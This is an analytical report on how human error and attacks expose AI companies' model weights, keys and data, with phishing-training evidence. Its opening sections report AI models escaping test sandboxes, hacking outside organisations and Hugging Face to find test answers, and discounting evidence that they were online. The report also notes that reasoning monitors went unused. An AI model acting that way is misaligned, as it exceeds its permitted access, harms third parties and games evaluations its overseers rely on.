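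Anthropic found these incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The two organisations it had reached by then had noticed nothing. Anthropic acknowledged that both companies could have confirmed before the tests that the environment was closed, watched the logs as the tests ran or reviewed them more thoroughly afterwards. It conceded in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration itself.

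Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts the review had missed. It involved the same misconfiguration, so this partner's environments had given models unintended internet access at least six months before anyone noticed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. Its later assessment partly withdrew that description. The models had tended to explain away good evidence that they were on the real internet, and Anthropic now counts this biased reasoning, along with recklessness, as misalignment. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened in properly isolated environments. The incidents therefore count as both human error and misconduct by the models, much as a loss that an error made possible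 counts as both error and attack.

OpenAI's test environment had no direct internet access. According to OpenAI (2026), the models could reach only an internal service that supplied software packages, and they escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in it. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, with no evidence of tampering with the public models. Checking the settings would not have revealed the flaw, and no patch existed, so the escape itself was not a staff error by the test for software flaws given earlier.

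Staff decisions still played a part in what followed. One OpenAI team had seen signs of forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in July did not learn of the signs' significance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company also had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning but did not apply it to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of that system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems.

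Other organisations' mistakes helped the models. The models used credentials that people had left exposed on the public internet. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* reported that they also ran code through a service that a customer of the cloud company Modal had made accessible to anyone, with no login required. Modal said that its own platform was not compromised.

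Microsoft's scanner and OpenAI's staff had each detected a warning sign that led to no corrective action. Anthropic found a similar problem in a separate review of its training environments, where human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms. Adding another detector does little good if the people who receive its warnings have too many to examine or no clear duty to pass them on.

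Neither company reported that model weights had left its systems. Anthropic's tests ran on separate infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems, but OpenAI's models gained administrator access to an internal research cluster. OpenAI then encrypted the prototype model mainly responsible, withdrew researchers' access to it and tightened access to weights generally.

A folder that a company exposes by mistake is likely to be found sooner now than in 2020. Microsoft's link stood open for almost three years with no known abuse, but AI agents can now easily search for open services and stray credentials. Nolan says ordinary coding tools can do the same for files left on public servers.

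### How frontier weights could be published by mistake

None of these cases exposed the weights of a closed frontier model. The Claude Code leak shows how easily a company can accidentally publish something valuable, but weights differ from that code in three relevant ways.

| | Claude Code | Weights of a closed frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Size | The stray file was 59.8 megabytes | About two terabytes for a trillion weights, some 33,000 times as much |
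| Storage | Build files, and an archive in cloud storage open to anyone with the link | Restricted systems in computing clusters, plus any extra copies |
| Release path | Frequent updates to a public registry | Normally none, since customers send requests to the company's servers |

The strongest protection is probably the lack of a process for releasing weights. Anthropic meant to publish a version of Claude Code but included the wrong material with it. A company that only sells access to its model has no routine step at which staff send weights to the public, so there is no weight release in which they could include the wrong file. The protection is weaker at a company that publishes some models and keeps others closed, because the same people may use the same tools for both. Material can also reach a public site without a person releasing it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused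 by one of its models* (2026) noted that in July 2026 OpenAI paused a pre-release model after it had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub.

Nobody would add two terabytes of model weights to a routine software update without noticing, because the upload would take hours or fail. But size doesn't prevent someone from accidentally sharing a link to the weights. Microsoft's link exposed as much data as 19 models of that size. Once a link is exposed, the size of the files only slows the download, by hours on a fast connection. That delay helps if the company notices the mistake in time, but not if the link stays open for years.

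Restricted storage also protects weights. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. With this default, a forgotten setting keeps the weights inside the cluster, whereas in the website leak it exposed files. The block does not protect a copy that someone has already moved elsewhere.

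Suppose a company publishes small models and keeps its best one closed. An engineer copies the closed model's weights to a general cloud storage account so that an outside tester can run them, and leaves the copy unencrypted. A colleague later creates a public link to one of the small models but mistakenly sets the link to cover the whole account. A scanner detects the link, but the warning is marked as a false alarm. Someone outside the company then finds the account and has time to download the weights.

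That chain of events is longer than the one behind either of Anthropic's leaks, which needed little more than a default setting and a forgotten step. But apart from the secret weights and the hostile finder, nearly everything in it happened at Microsoft. The events are also not independent, so it would be wrong to give each a small probability and multiply them. A team in a hurry is more likely to make the extra copy, choose the broadest sharing option and dismiss the warning.

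Accidental publication of frontier weights is therefore possible, but much less likely than another leak of code or documents. Research secrets have none of the three protections. A training recipe can fit in a file far smaller than the leaked source map, and it may be stored on the same systems as ordinary drafts and code. A company that publishes software and blog posts every week also has many chances to release it by mistake.

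The computer backups in Microsoft's storage account contained passwords and secret keys. If one such key gave access to a company's model weights, an attacker could download them even if no one had published them.

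## Leaked credentials and access given to outsiders

Programs log in to one another with keys, long strings of characters that work like passwords. A key leaks when someone writes it where outsiders can read it. The leak leads to a loss only if an outsider finds the key while it still works and it opens something worth taking.

Credential leaks usually start with a shortcut. For example, a developer testing a script pastes an access key into the code to get it running, then uploads the script without removing the key. The notebooks in which AI researchers keep their code also save whatever the code printed, which can include a key. Logs may record whole requests between programs, including the keys they contain.

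Finding a leaked key takes little skill. In *How Bad Can It Git?*, Meli, McNiece and Reaves (2019) watched GitHub's public search for new files containing keys and typically detected one about 20 seconds after its upload. Roughly two weeks later, four-fifths of the keys were still on GitHub. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not try the keys, so they could not determine how many worked.

### How often keys leak

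The largest running count of leaked credentials comes from GitGuardian, a French company that scans public uploads to GitHub and sells software for finding exposed keys. Its *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* counted about 29 million new secrets in 2025, 34 per cent more than the year before. GitGuardian has a commercial interest in a high count, and this one covers all of public GitHub, including students' exercises and abandoned hobby projects, so it is almost no guide to the rate at a frontier AI company.

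According to the same report, 64 per cent of the keys that GitGuardian had confirmed as working in 2022 still worked in early 2026. GitGuardian tests some types of key by making a harmless request to the service that issued them. Many developers presumably never learned of the leak. Others probably deleted the key from their code without realising they also needed to cancel it with the service.

Code written with AI assistance contains leaked keys more often. GitGuardian found a secret in 3.2 per cent of the uploads that listed Claude Code as a co-author, against 1.5 per cent of public uploads overall. The previous edition of its report found secrets in 6.4 per cent of projects that used Copilot, GitHub's assistant, against 4.6 per cent of public projects in general.

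The assistants may not cause the difference. People who use them may be less experienced, or may be building new products that connect to many paid services and so need more keys. Leaked keys for AI services rose by 81 per cent in 2025, which fits the second explanation. But the tools themselves could plausibly contribute too. To connect an assistant to other services, a developer often fills in a configuration file, and some setup guides show the key written directly into it. GitGuardian found about 24,000 secrets in files of one such type. A fair test would compare the same developers doing similar work with and without an assistant, which neither comparison did.

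In November 2025 Wiz published the results of a search of GitHub for secrets belonging to companies on Forbes magazine's AI 50, a list of leading private AI firms. It reported that 65 per cent of them had leaked at least one key that Wiz could verify. The search covered the companies' official code as well as old versions, deleted copies, the logs of automated builds and the personal accounts of staff. A company that scans only its own official code would miss much of this material.

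Wiz also sells scanning, and its 65 per cent figure is a share of companies rather than keys, so a firm that leaked one key to a minor service counts as much as a firm that leaked access to its main systems. The figure also doesn't show that more code means more leaks. One company with no public code projects and only 14 members on GitHub leaked a key, while another with 60 projects and 28 members had no leak that Wiz could find. Almost half of Wiz's warnings either failed to reach the company or got no answer, which gives an attacker more time to find the same key.

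### What the leaked keys opened

The most serious key Wiz described belonged to a leading AI company it did not name. A careless upload at the company left the key in a deleted copy of a code project, and it gave access to about 1,000 private models on Hugging Face. Anyone who found the key, even an amateur, could probably have downloaded the weights. Wiz did not report that anyone had, and private models are not necessarily frontier models.

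A better-documented leak took place at xAI, the developer of Grok. Krebs (2025) reported in *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* that an employee had published an API key on GitHub that gave access to at least 60 private or customised models, including unreleased versions of Grok. GitGuardian's scanner had alerted the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team directly.

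Publishing the xAI key was probably a slip. Leaving it active for two months after a warning was a separate failure, and a more instructive one because the same thing happened with the Microsoft alert that was treated as a false alarm. In both cases a detector worked and nobody acted on it. The damage from the xAI leak was limited because the key let its holder send questions to the models and read the answers, but not download the weights, and the access ended when xAI cancelled the key.

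The type of key that leaks matters more than the number of leaks. AI companies give every customer a key for using a model, and thousands of leaks of these keys would not expose the weights. Keys for reading the model's files should be rare, but a leak of just one could expose the weights.

### The Fireworks AI breaches

Neither Wiz nor Krebs reported a theft. Thefts with valid credentials are common, however. Verizon found stolen credentials in 39 per cent of breaches, and in October 2026 a theft using valid credentials reached model weights. Fireworks AI, a Californian company with more than 10,000 customers, runs openly available models for other businesses and helps them train their own versions.

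On 6 October, Fireworks found that someone was using its internal credentials without authorisation. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that the intruder had accessed the settings of evaluation jobs, the automated runs in which customers test their models. Customers had stored keys and tokens there so the jobs could log in to other services. In its first bulletin, Fireworks said it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or live traffic.

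In the first bulletin, "no evidence" meant only that nobody had found any yet. A month later the company had to widen its account. It had hired Unit 42, the investigations team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, and on 9 November it disclosed that the early October breach had also affected account and billing information. For a limited set of accounts, the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to the bulletin quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

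The second entry came through an outside cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. Criminals attacked that company on 23 October and the next day used it to reach the Fireworks machines and run their own program, which exposed more customer data. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, reported for the Chinese technology site DoNews that Fireworks detected the intrusion the same day and has seen no successful entry into its customer-facing systems since 25 October. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, whose report Claims Journal republished, that the breach included tens of thousands of files.

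Fireworks blames a criminal group that engages in "LLMjacking", stealing access to language models and reselling it while the victim pays the bill. This can be lucrative. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google's security teams have seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) points out that the motive is Fireworks' own account and that nobody outside the company has confirmed it. If it is right, the thieves were looking for keys when they found the weights.

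Fireworks has not named the customers whose weights the intruders reached. "Incomplete models" could mean models whose training had not finished, which is how 杨 renders it, or models for which the thieves obtained only some of the files. Fireworks works mainly with open models, whose original weights anyone can download, so the loss was probably the extra training that customers had paid for. Nothing published suggests that the intruders reached the weights of a closed frontier model. But the case shows that an ordinary criminal group, OC3 on RAND's scale, can reach a company's unpublished weights through its supplier.

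### How the breach spread to customers

Three customers have traced their own incidents to Fireworks. David cautions that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three, though the dates are consistent with that.

At Uber, the intruder used the supplier's credentials on 7 October to read images of driving licences and other personal details. The supplier, Fireworks, told Uber two days later, and Uber cut the connection (Sriram, *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach*, 2026). State filings show that the breach affected 149,346 people (HotHardware, *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses*, 2026). Uber had built the storage area for Fireworks and had alerts in place, but David reports that they never went off. Because the credentials were valid, the theft may have looked like the supplier's normal work.

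Notion, which makes workplace software, had used Fireworks to sort its users' conversations with an AI assistant by topic. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) shows how slowly a customer may learn what it has lost. Fireworks first told Notion on 2 November that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be synthetic test material. Notion disconnected from Fireworks the next morning and deleted everything it held there the day after. Fireworks did not warn Notion until 6 November that customer data might be involved, and the final dataset, confirmed on 8 November, contained chat transcripts. The incident affected fewer than 1 per cent of workspaces, and most of the transcripts had no label showing who had written them. Notion advised affected customers to replace any passwords or keys they had pasted into a chat.

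The clearest example of one leaked key leading to others is the incident at Cursor, a maker of AI coding software. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the company had given Fireworks a key to a storage folder containing records of coding sessions, which Cursor had permission to use for training models. An attacker obtained the key from Fireworks and copied the records, a small number of which contained working credentials that Cursor's redaction had missed.

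The attacker used those credentials to get into some of Cursor's internal tools and took archived source code, support emails and more credentials that users had sent to the support team. On 29 October the attacker used one of the stolen credentials to place a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the store from which Cursor users install add-ons. It stayed there for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it. Developers who believed they were installing Anthropic's software may have given criminals access to their machines, even though Anthropic had made no error and its product had no flaw.

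The key gave read-only access to the folder, but that was enough to copy everything in it, and the records made further access possible. The attack did not affect Cursor's production systems or the app, because the company ships its software from a separate system that the attacker never entered.

How much of all this was human error? The published accounts settle fewer of the steps than one would like.

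| Step | Whose part | Error by staff? |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder obtains internal credentials | Fireworks | Unknown, since Fireworks has not explained how |
| Intruder breaks into the cloud supplier | The supplier | Unknown |
| Development machines offer a way to customer data | Fireworks | Probably a design decision |
| Shared records still contain working keys | Cursor | Yes, an enabling error |
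| Support messages contain keys | Cursor's users, and Cursor for keeping them | Partly, but the first mistake was the users' |
| Theft with valid credentials raises no alert | Uber | Unclear; the alerts may have had the wrong design |

Only one row is a plain yes. Because of the unknowns, the evidence does not show whether the Fireworks breaches were caused by human error or by a skilled attacker. It does support the narrower claim that, after the first entry, most of the spread depended on keys that gave too much access or were stored in the wrong place. Cursor's repairs also suggest this. It has searched more of its internal data for stray keys and, where possible, restricted its credentials so that they work only from the intended location.

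### Suppliers as a route to AI companies

Fireworks was one of several such cases. In April 2026 the cloud company Vercel reported a break-in that it traced to a "small, third-party AI tool", according to iTnews' *Cloud deployment firm Vercel breached, advises secrets rotation*. In May, hackers entered a cloud account of Braintrust, which helps companies monitor their AI systems and stores their keys to AI models for that purpose. The company told customers to replace those keys, according to Paganini (2026) in *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks*. SecurityWeek added that one customer was confirmed as affected and three others had noticed suspicious jumps in usage. Arghire (2026) reported in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* that these three more suppliers to software developers had disclosed hacks by early November.

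These suppliers attract thieves because each holds keys for many customers. A thief who breaks into a supplier may get hundreds of companies' keys for the same effort as breaking into one company. A customer can lose data this way without making a mistake, so we can judge it only on how much it handed over to the supplier and how much the supplier's key could open.

For a frontier company, the most dangerous supplier breach would be at one that holds the weights themselves. RAND's list of places where weights need protection includes another organisation's premises, where the developer depends on that organisation's staff and cloud providers. Most suppliers don't hold weights. They handle customer support, data labelling, websites or testing, and a breach there is more likely to expose research material or a way into internal tools, as it did at Cursor.

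### LLaMA and Miqu

So far, outsiders have misused access that the owner meant for someone else. In each of the two best-known leaks of language model weights, the developer had deliberately given the files to outsiders, and someone passed them on.

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 as a set of four models, the largest with 65 billion weights. It offered them to academics, public bodies and other researchers who applied and agreed to use them only for non-commercial research. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process but kept sharing the models with researchers.

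Posting the files was deliberate, so it was not human error in the sense used here. Meta's part is harder to classify. It chose to send complete copies to many people it did not employ, with only a licence agreement to stop them from passing the weights on. If Meta expected the agreement to hold, it made a mistake in Reason's sense, because the plan itself was bad. If it foresaw a leak and thought the research worth the risk, it made no error. In July 2023 Meta let almost anyone download the successor, Llama 2, and use it commercially, which gives some support to the second reading.

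The French company Mistral also had a model leaked through a customer. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, and people who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral Medium, which customers could query but not download. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed the connection, writing that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model that Mistral had built by retraining Llama 2.

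The leaked version was quantised, so each weight took up fewer bits than in the original. At five bits a weight, a model with 70 billion weights fits into about 44 gigabytes, small enough for a memory stick, and loses only a little quality. The copy also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help the developer trace a leak. A watermark may deter a recipient who knows about it, but this one did not prevent the leak and could not help recover the file.

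Here too the recipient acted deliberately, though apparently without malice, and the developer had chosen to hand over a copy. Neither leak fits the choice between staff mistakes and sophisticated attack, since neither involved an engineer at Meta or Mistral publishing the wrong file or a hacker defeating the company's defences. The two leaks support the claim that human error is the main danger to weights only if decisions to trust outsiders count as errors. They are better evidence that the number of people outside the company who hold a full copy has a large effect on the risk.

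Closed frontier companies mostly let customers query a model without giving them the weight files. This arrangement can also fail, but with different consequences than when outsiders have the files.

### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of companies, including Amazon, Apple, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, access to its Mythos model. It kept the group small because hackers could exploit the model's unusual ability to find software flaws. Unauthorised users still gained access on the first day, according to *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* (Miller, 2026).

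Bloomberg, which broke the story that month, reported that the users belonged to a private online forum and that one worked for an Anthropic contractor. They had guessed the model's online location from the way Anthropic had named earlier models. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's environment and had no evidence that the activity had reached its own systems.

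If that version of events is right, the users broke the rules deliberately, because they knew they were not supposed to have the model, and Anthropic or its supplier had left a user account with more access than its holder's work required. A predictable address does no harm by itself, because the server can still check whether the account has permission to use the model. The weak point was therefore probably the permissions. It is not publicly known whether somebody set them wrongly or nobody thought to narrow them before the launch.

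The users could query Mythos but did not obtain its weights, so Anthropic could still monitor their use and revoke their access. Meta could not do this to anyone who had downloaded LLaMA. Even temporary use of a model restricted because of its capabilities may be harmful, since users who lose access still know about any software flaws the model found for them.

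## Deceived and overburdened staff, and what training changes

An attacker who finds no leaked key can try to trick an employee into giving access. In phishing, the attacker sends a message that seems to come from someone the employee trusts. In pretexting, the attacker uses an invented story, often told by phone or over several messages. Verizon's 2025 report recorded social engineering of this kind in 23 per cent of breaches. Many companies respond by training staff, and field experiments at several large employers now give a rough estimate of the training's effect.

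### How a routine task lets an attacker in

Suppose an engineer receives an email saying that a colleague has shared a document. The link leads to a copy of the company's login page at a slightly different web address. The engineer types a password, and the attacker's server immediately enters it on the real site. The real site requires a one-time code, so the fake page shows a field for one too, and the engineer enters it. The real site then issues a session token, which keeps a browser logged in, and the attacker saves it. The fake page may then forward the engineer to a real document so that nothing seems wrong.

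The engineer logs in like this several times a day, and only the web address is different. In Reason's terms, logging in at the wrong address is a mistake and not a slip, and how much harm follows depends on the login system. If the engineer used a security key, which responds only to the genuine site, the attacker in this example would get a password but no session.

Pretexting often targets people whose job is to help others. For example, a caller might tell the IT help desk that they are an engineer with a new phone and a deadline in an hour, and ask for a login reset. A help-desk worker will soon hear complaints if they turn away real engineers, but may never find out that they helped an impostor. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) cites estimates that the group Scattered Spider compromised 9,931 accounts at more than 130 organisations in 2022 and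 2023, and that the casino company MGM Resorts alone lost about $100 million. The group reportedly got into MGM by phoning its help desk.

### What training does to click rates

Many large employers test their staff with fake phishing emails. Anyone who clicks lands on a page that explains the trick, a method known as embedded training. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analysed a 2023 trial of this method at UC San Diego Health, a large Californian healthcare organisation. The organisation randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups and sent each employee one fake email a month for eight months. In one group, people who clicked saw only an error page. In the other four, they saw training pages that were either static or interactive, and either general or adapted to the email that had fooled them.

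The groups with training clicked on about 12 per cent of emails, against just under 14 per cent for the group without it, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. The number of people makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the benefit is small. One reason is that few staff studied the material. Between 37 and 51 per cent of training sessions, depending on the type of page, ended as soon as they began, and staff completed only 24 per cent of sessions. The method also reaches only people who click, a median of about 10 per cent of staff in each exercise.

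People who had completed an interactive exercise were 19 per cent less likely to fail later than people who had seen one and left. Ho and colleagues think the exercise itself may have helped, since people who completed a static page showed no such benefit. But those who completed the interactive exercise may instead have been more careful to begin with, because they had to answer every question, whereas completing a static page only required scrolling to a button.

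The organisation also required staff to take an online security course every year. Those who had taken it in the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier. If the course had a permanent benefit, this comparison would miss it, but earlier studies found that knowledge from such training fades within months.

In an earlier trial, employees assigned to embedded training clicked more often than those who were not. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports the 15-month trial, run at a company of more than 56,000 people in logistics, finance, transport and IT services. The company sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees, and half of them were shown a training page if they fell for one. That half clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the other half. They also did more of what a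 real attacker would want, such as entering a password or enabling macros (small programs inside a document).

A follow-up questionnaire suggested a reason. Of the respondents who remembered the training page, 43 per cent said that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40 per cent said that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so this is only a hint. A later study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, 2024), concluded that embedded training works by reminding people of the threat, and that employees rarely read the content because they lack time and see little use in it. If so, a company could get most of the benefit from a short reminder.

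People can close voluntary training pages, which may be why the pages fail. Rozema and Davis tested compulsory training at an American financial technology firm, sending each of 12,511 employees one fake email after the training period. Some employees had watched lectures and taken a quiz, others had also done interactive exercises, and the rest had received no training. Of the trained staff, 10.5 per cent clicked, compared with 9.8 per cent of the untrained.

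However, the untrained group had only 462 people, because the firm needed nearly everyone trained to satisfy its regulators, so the difference between the two rates has a margin of error of nearly three percentage points either way. The result makes a large benefit unlikely but is compatible with one the size of San Diego's. In *Does Phishing Training Work?*, an early poster apparently on the same experiment, Rozema and Davis (2025) announced that interactive training raised reporting of suspicious mail by 37 per cent. In the full paper, the reporting rates were 9.9 and 8.9 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

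*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large analysis, examines 17 fake-email campaigns covering 19,341 faculty and staff at a research university between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one fake email clicked on the next one 20 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for people who had not. Most of that gap reflects lasting differences between people, but Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and then seeing the training page also raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

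The increase almost disappeared when the page appealed to emotion or gave simple rules of thumb, and also urged people to report suspicious mail. Everyone who clicked saw some page, so the data cannot separate the effect of the page from the effect of clicking and facing no consequences. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but it might explain why one trial found a slight benefit and another a slight harm.

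### The choice of lure matters more

In the San Diego study, the content of the email affected the click rate far more than training did. The table shows click rates for five of the ten lures, averaged across the four training groups.

| Subject of the fake email | Clicked, no training | Clicked, training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.9% |
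| Building evacuation plan | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Change to vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

Training cut clicks on the login warning by two-thirds, but few people fell for that lure even without training. Training made almost no difference to the lure that fooled nearly a third of the staff. An attacker can try several lures and keep the one that works, so the bottom row matters more for security than the top one.

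Rozema and Davis found a similar pattern using a scale from the US standards institute NIST. The scale rates an email as harder to detect if it has few visible flaws and fits the recipient's normal work. Staff clicked on 7 per cent of the easy emails and 15 per cent of the hard ones. They point out that a company aiming for a click rate of around 2 per cent can meet that target by sending easy emails.

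Most of the favourable evidence lacks an untrained group for comparison. *Security awareness training can curb phishing* (Davison, 2026) reports a claim by KnowBe4, which sells training, that organisations in Africa can cut susceptibility to phishing by 79 per cent after a year of training. The company's worldwide data cover 14.8 million users, but without an untrained group, nobody can tell how much of a fall comes from training and how much from easier emails, staff turnover or people learning to recognise the tests.

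*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) provides the best independent evidence for training. The study followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 European subsidiaries of one holding company through 2024. Anyone who fell for a fake email had to complete a short course before resuming normal work. The failure rate fell from 8.5 per cent in January to an average of 4.2 per cent in the last quarter. New employees made up less than a tenth of the workforce during hiring periods but accounted for about a quarter of the failures, as one would expect if the programme was helping everyone else.

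This study also had no untrained group, and success rates for the 31 email templates ranged from zero to 36 per cent. Tóth and colleagues stress that about 70 per cent of those who failed once never failed again, but this is not evidence of learning. Even if training had no effect, about 78 per cent of those who failed at all would have failed only once, assuming every employee received ten emails and had the study's average 5.1 per cent chance of failing each.

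A meta-analysis of 69 studies by Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) helps explain why training looks better in some studies than in others. Training improved knowledge and attitudes by 1.02 standard deviations, a large effect. It improved behaviour by an estimated 0.36 standard deviations, with a range of uncertainty from −0.09 to 0.80, so the true effect could be zero. Prümmer told Cybersecurity Dive that the field had become "extremely good" at changing the precursors of behaviour but not the behaviour itself. A company that tests its staff with a quiz after each course will therefore tend to overestimate how much the training has changed their behaviour.

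This evidence suggests that ordinary training lowers click rates by a couple of percentage points at most, and that compulsory, continuous programmes might do better. Even halving the rate, as the European programme may have done, would help a large organisation less than one might think.

### One click among many recipients

Over time, a large share of a workforce will click on a phishing email. In San Diego, 9.7 per cent of staff fell for a fake one in the first month, and 56 per cent had done so at least once by the eighth. In the 15-month company study, 32 per cent did. Hundreds of the San Diego employees avoided seven fake emails and then clicked on the eighth, so a company cannot protect itself just by identifying a few gullible employees.

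An attacker often needs to deceive only one person. If each of *n* recipients clicks with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one clicks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 200 people and a click rate of 2 per cent, that chance is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent. Halving the click rate lowers it only to about 87 per cent.

| Recipients | At least one click, 2% rate | At least one click, 1% rate |
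|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 10% |
| 50 | 64% | 39% |
| 200 | 98% | 87% |

To bring the chance that at least one of 200 people clicks down to one in two, the company would need a click rate of 0.35 per cent, well below the rate for any lure in San Diego. But with ten people, halving the click rate nearly halves the chance. Training is therefore worth more if few employees hold the access an attacker wants.

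The independence assumption is only approximately true. If a lure suits the moment, such as a fake payroll notice on payday, many people click, and on other days nobody does. For the same average click rate, this makes it less likely that at least one person will click on a given email. An early report can also make clicks less independent, because the security team can delete the email before others open it.

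Not every click leads to a break-in, either. In the company study, people went on to a dangerous action after 73 per cent of clicks. If better login technology meant that only one click in ten gave the attacker anything useful, the chance of at least one useful click among 200 people would be 33 per cent, and halving the click rate would cut that to 18 per cent. So training and technical controls support each other, and training does little for a large workforce if any single click is enough for a break-in.

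### Warnings and reports

The company study also tested a simpler measure, a warning banner above the suspicious email. Employees without banners clicked 3,964 times, while an equally large group with a short banner clicked 1,427 times, 64 per cent less. A longer banner listing reasons for suspicion did not do significantly better. The real benefit is probably smaller, because the company put these banners only on its fake emails, and some employees may have learned that a banner meant a test. A real filter would also flag harmless messages, and people might start to ignore the banners. Still, the effect was far larger than that of any training page in these trials, and the banner appeared when employees had to decide whether to click.

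Staff can also help detect phishing. The company gave employees a button for reporting suspicious mail, and about 10 per cent of the reports on fake emails arrived within five minutes of delivery and 30 to 40 per cent within half an hour. Lain and colleagues calculate that if an attacker emailed 100 people at a similar company, between 8 and 25 of them would report it, very probably at least one within five minutes. Employees' reports were correct 68 per cent of the time, or 79 per cent if reports of spam count as correct. Automatic checks handled most of them, leaving the IT department with about one and a half emails a day to examine by hand.

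Employees also reported 918 real phishing emails in the last five months of the study. By searching for similar messages, the researchers found 252 campaigns totaling 28,830 emails. Employees did not tire of reporting over the 15 months, and those who were told they had been right were more likely to report again.

Staff may not report a fake email soon enough to prevent the first click. At the financial technology firm, 17 fake emails were both reported and clicked, and only 9 of them were reported before the first click. For those 9, the first report typically came about half an hour before the click, so the security team would need an automatic way to remove the message. If an attacker emails only one researcher, no colleague can report the message first.

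These results support judging a programme by more than its click rate. Townsend (2026), in *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing*, uses data from 2.47 million simulated attacks to argue that organisations should also count reports and leaked credentials. A team in which 5 per cent click but somebody reports the attack within two minutes may be safer than one in which 2 per cent click and nobody reports it.

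### Why capable people break rules

Phishing works on people who are trying to follow the rules. Other exposures begin when an employee knowingly breaks a rule, for example when a researcher copies weights to a laptop for the weekend. *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999), by Anne Adams and Angela Sasse, challenged security staff's long-held view that employees who break rules are careless. The study drew on 139 questionnaire responses and 30 interviews, mainly about passwords.

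Employees had to remember many passwords and change them often, so they wrote them down or chose ones that were easy to guess. Some shared work within a team but had individual passwords, which made the rule against sharing passwords look pointless. Security departments told them little about actual threats, so they guessed what needed protection, often wrongly. Adams and Sasse concluded that most of these employees were willing to behave securely but that the rules did not fit their work. Their remedy was to design systems around that work and explain the reasons for the rules.

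Adam Beautement, Angela Sasse and Mike Wonham developed this into a theory in *The Compliance Budget* (2008), after interviewing 17 employees of two large companies. They argue that employees weigh the burden of following a rule, such as lost time or annoyed colleagues, against its benefit to themselves and the company. Employees will accept some inconvenience for the company's sake, but each new demand brings them closer to their limit. Once they reach it, they comply only when it is easy or when someone is checking.

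For example, an engineer might accept a long login every morning and a yearly training course. Then the company adds a two-day wait for permission to move a file between computing clusters. The engineer has to finish an experiment by the next day, so he or she sends the file through a personal cloud account. On this theory, the login and the course contributed to the violation, though a manager looking at that incident alone would blame the engineer or the file rule. A company could reduce such violations by dropping a requirement that achieves little, and the annual course in San Diego would be a candidate.

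The budget is a metaphor, and 17 interviews cannot show how large it is or whether people draw on one shared allowance for all rules. Employees may judge each rule separately. The practical advice is similar either way, because employees will break the rules less often if the approved method takes ten minutes instead of two days. The theory also applies to training. Ho and colleagues suggest that staff close training pages because security is a secondary goal when they use their computers. They found no sign that staff were growing tired of repeated sessions, which counts a little against the idea of a budget running out.

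### Developers and their tools

Technical skill does not remove the problem, because the tools skilled people use can also lead them into mistakes. In *You Get Where You're Looking For* (2016), Yasemin Acar and colleagues gave 54 Android developers programming tasks with security implications and varied the help they could use. Developers restricted to Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, wrote code that worked more often but was less secure than the code of those restricted to the official documentation. A developer with a deadline can see immediately that a program runs but may not discover for years that it is insecure.

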